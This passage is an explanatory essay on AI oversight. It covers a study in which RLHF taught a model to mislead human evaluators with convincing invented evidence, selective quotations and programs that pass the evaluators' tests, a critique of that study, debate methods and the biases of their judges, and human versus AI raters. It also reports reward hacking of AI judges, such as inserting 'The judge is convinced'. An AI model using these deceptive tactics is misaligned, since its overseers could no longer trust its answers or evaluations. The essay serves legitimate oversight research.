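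Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then checked the QuALITY answers. They had the full passage on screen and three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

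| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, imitating judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| QuALITY, imitating Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

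The rises of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong answers after training in both cases. The comparison covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the failed questions can't explain the rise. The share of correct answers barely changed.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Some arguments also quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, which misled even evaluators who checked the quotations. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read but tended to pass the evaluators' tests. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests,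 and the trained model's passed only 32.6%. Evaluators spotted the fault in the untrained model's program because its structure was clear, but accepted the trained model's program after it passed all three tests they wrote.

The evaluators don't seem to have put less effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY answers from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness instead of one that imitated approval. False acceptances then rose much less, which suggests the flawed reward caused most of the original rise.

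### Objections to the experiment

Reading a QuALITY passage takes about 15 minutes at normal speed, so evaluators could read only about a fifth of it in the time they had. Many of their misses probably involved sentences they never read. Raters on tight quotas may work under similar pressure, but the acceptance rates are a poor guide to how raters with time to check would perform.

A more serious objection concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the QuALITY reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training saw only the opening of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that in about 88% of cases this was too little to settle the question. The model therefore usually could not work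 out the right answer, and its main remaining way to earn reward was to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read texts that long, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of stagnating. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not repeat that training.

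In a reply printed with another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues said the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They had withheld the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and they pointed out that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short. But the original paper presented the training as standard practice and mentioned neither the withheld passage nor the shortened inputs.

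The critique covers only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, so it doesn't show how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors are. If evaluators accepted 70% of them, as in the original study, they would accept wrong answers to about 20% of all questions, compared with roughly 23% before training. The model would be much more accurate, but evaluators would accept almost as many wrong answers as before.

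The evaluators in the original study had the passages, so the study is still good evidence that a model trained to score well with a judge that can't see the source text can learn to fool hurried people who have it. It is weak evidence that ordinary training has the same effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment measured how strong that incentive is.

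In newer experiments, models have exploited AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a model trained without an opponent learned tricks such as impersonation and inserting the remark "The judge is convinced". Training with an opponent reduced the problem.

### What does debate ask of the human judge?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to expose each other's errors by arguing over a question, while a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debaters follow a single line of disagreement until they reach a statement the human can judge. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

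One of their examples is counting the prime numbers in a large range, which a person could not do directly. Alice gives a total for the whole range and a total for half of it. If her answer is false, at least one half must also have a false total, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat this until a single number is left, which takes 20 halvings for a range of about a million numbers. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction along the way and check whether the last number is prime, but a judge who gets that check wrong awards the debate to the dishonest debater.

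Irving and colleagues tested a simple version with an image classifier as the judge. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge saw only six of its pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The judge's errors on random pixels were scattered across the digits, but the liar, looking for a way to win, exploited the judge's most consistent weaknesses. Its successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy, for instance, to pass off a 4 as a 9.

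*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) applies the same distinction between random and systematic errors to human judges, who check the claims at the ends of a debate's branching argument. Asking a question enough times can correct for random mistakes, but the debate also has to work when people get some questions systematically wrong.

### What happens over twenty checks?

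Other forms of oversight break a hard task into parts and have people check every part. Suppose an answer rests on 20 claims, each with a quotation, and all 20 must be right. The rater from the first worked example accepted 925 claims, of which 905 were correct. If errors and misses are independent, the chance that an answer which passes all 20 checks is entirely correct is:

(905 / 925)²⁰ ≈ 65%

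About 35% of the answers that pass contain an error, although only 2.2% of the accepted claims are wrong. Because of false alarms, the rater accepts only 905 of every 950 correct claims, so an entirely correct answer passes all 20 checks (905 / 950)²⁰, or about 38%, of the time. To get the share of passing answers that contain an error down to 5% without changing the false-alarm rate, the rater would have to cut the miss rate from 40% to under 5%.

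The 35% figure assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in a few bad answers, fewer than 35% of the accepted answers will be flawed. But if all 20 claims support one conclusion and rest on the same misread source, a rater who misses the mistake once may miss it 20 times, and the 20 approvals then provide little more evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods don't yet have a good way to combine such correlated evidence.

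Debate has an advantage here because the opponent can point to the weakest of the 20 claims and quote the sentence that contradicts it, so the judge makes one check instead of 20. In the *DeepFact* study, PhD students who had wrongly judged a claim changed their minds four times out of five when an AI checker argued for the correct verdict. If a judge did as well in a debate, a liar with one false claim would win about 20% of the time, compared with 40% against an unaided rater. The liar can still raise those odds by choosing the kind of claim people find hardest to judge.

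### Do verified quotations make the last check safe?

In several debate experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. Debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) supported their arguments with quotations, and the judge could question them between turns. Chandna and colleagues describe a later experiment in which a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word.

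Checking quotations with a program stops debaters from inventing them, but the judge still has to decide whether a quotation supports the claim. A debater arguing that engineers found rust in all four cables of the footbridge could quote only "its four cables" from the phrase "rust in two of its four cables". The program would verify the quotation, and the opponent would need to supply the missing words.

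*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that longer debates about stories the judges couldn't see made them more accurate than hearing from a single adviser. Earlier debates of one or two turns on the same kind of question did not significantly improve accuracy. When judges could see as much as the debaters, debate did not consistently improve on answering directly. Most successful experiments therefore tested whether debate can substitute for a source the judge can't see, rather than whether it helps judges catch errors in a source they can see.

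Dunn, in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, studied the last human step by trying to defeat written checking procedures. Dunn thought it was mostly straightforward to compare a claim with its source, and advised rejecting borderline cases. Deciding whether to trust the source was much harder. One procedure required several reputable sources and another found by the checker. It still let through the false claim that scientists had conclusively shown that precognition, or paranormal foreknowledge, exists, because many apparently respectable works could be read as supporting it.

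This was one person's search for failures, without raters or measured accuracy. It supports the warning about unreliable sources, but the view that comparing a claim with its source is mostly straightforward holds only for the easier tasks. Annotators agree almost perfectly when they compare a one-line answer with a one-line reference, but they missed many errors in RAGTruth's longer answers. A debate would therefore suit people much better if it ended in a comparison of two short lines rather than a page to read.

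Presentation can sway debate judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or an early framing designed to anchor the judge. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range about 3 to 14), whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so rhetoric that wasn't selected this way may have a smaller effect. The human judges also couldn't consult the story, which made them more dependent on how each side presented its case.

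### Should AI raters replace people?

The simplest argument for replacing human raters is that AI raters make fewer mistakes on some tasks, as Jain and colleagues found for fact-checking. Models have also helped reviewers find many of the errors that earlier annotators left in benchmarks. If an answer depends on 20 checks, even a modest drop in the miss rate keeps many flawed answers from passing, and a model can read every source in full without getting tired. Training the next model on less accurate labels just because people supplied them would teach it more human mistakes.

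Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give Google DeepMind's reasons for using AI in oversight. They see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at human level, and they expect supervision to get harder as systems get further ahead of their supervisors, particularly when the systems work at great speed and scale. They therefore don't rely purely on human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems. One danger they describe is that a system confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, and human scrutiny doesn't expose them. A longer human review might do little against that. Besides using AI in oversight, their plan includes monitoring and access controls in case training fails, and treats the AI system like an untrusted insider.

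Others would reserve human raters for cases where they help most, such as sentences where Jain and colleagues' AI checker was unsure. This uses scarce human time well, but random audits would have to catch the AI's confident mistakes.

An audit can work even if the auditors miss errors, provided someone has measured how often they miss them. Suppose an AI rater approves 10,000 claims, 2% of them wrong, and a person audits 300 at random. The sample will contain about six errors. An auditor with the 40% miss rate used above will catch three or four and raise about 14 false alarms. Once a careful second check has removed the false alarms, dividing the number of confirmed errors by 0.6, the auditor's catch rate, gives a fair but rough estimate of how many errors the sample contains. The catch rate can be measured with planted errors, if people catch them about as often as the AI's real mistakes.

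The case for keeping people central is that AI systems may share errors. Bowkis and colleagues warn that common weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of different people. There is some evidence of this among AI judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was 89.61% accurate, only 0.06 percentage points better than its best member, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. AI judges can also be too lenient. In 14 of the 20 settings examined in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. A model trained to satisfy such a judge could learn to give the kinds of wrong answers that the judge consistently accepts.

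Carro and colleagues add evidence that people can learn from a debate when AI judges don't. They showed people and weaker models debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no gain. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

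Carro and colleagues conclude that fully automated oversight is risky, but their figures also support the opposite view. After a debate, people's accuracy improved to only a little better than a coin toss, while Claude Sonnet 4's declined but remained far higher. The people started low partly because the study was designed so that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Still, a developer choosing a single judge for these questions would choose a model.

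The case for using human raters is stronger when they work alongside an AI rater. Suppose an AI rater misses 10% of errors and a person misses 40%. If they miss errors independently and either can reject a claim, only 4% of errors get through. A second AI rater that misses the same 10% as the first would still let 10% through, so the person is the more useful addition despite being less accurate. That advantage disappears if people miss the same errors as the AI, and training a model to satisfy both raters would favour those errors.
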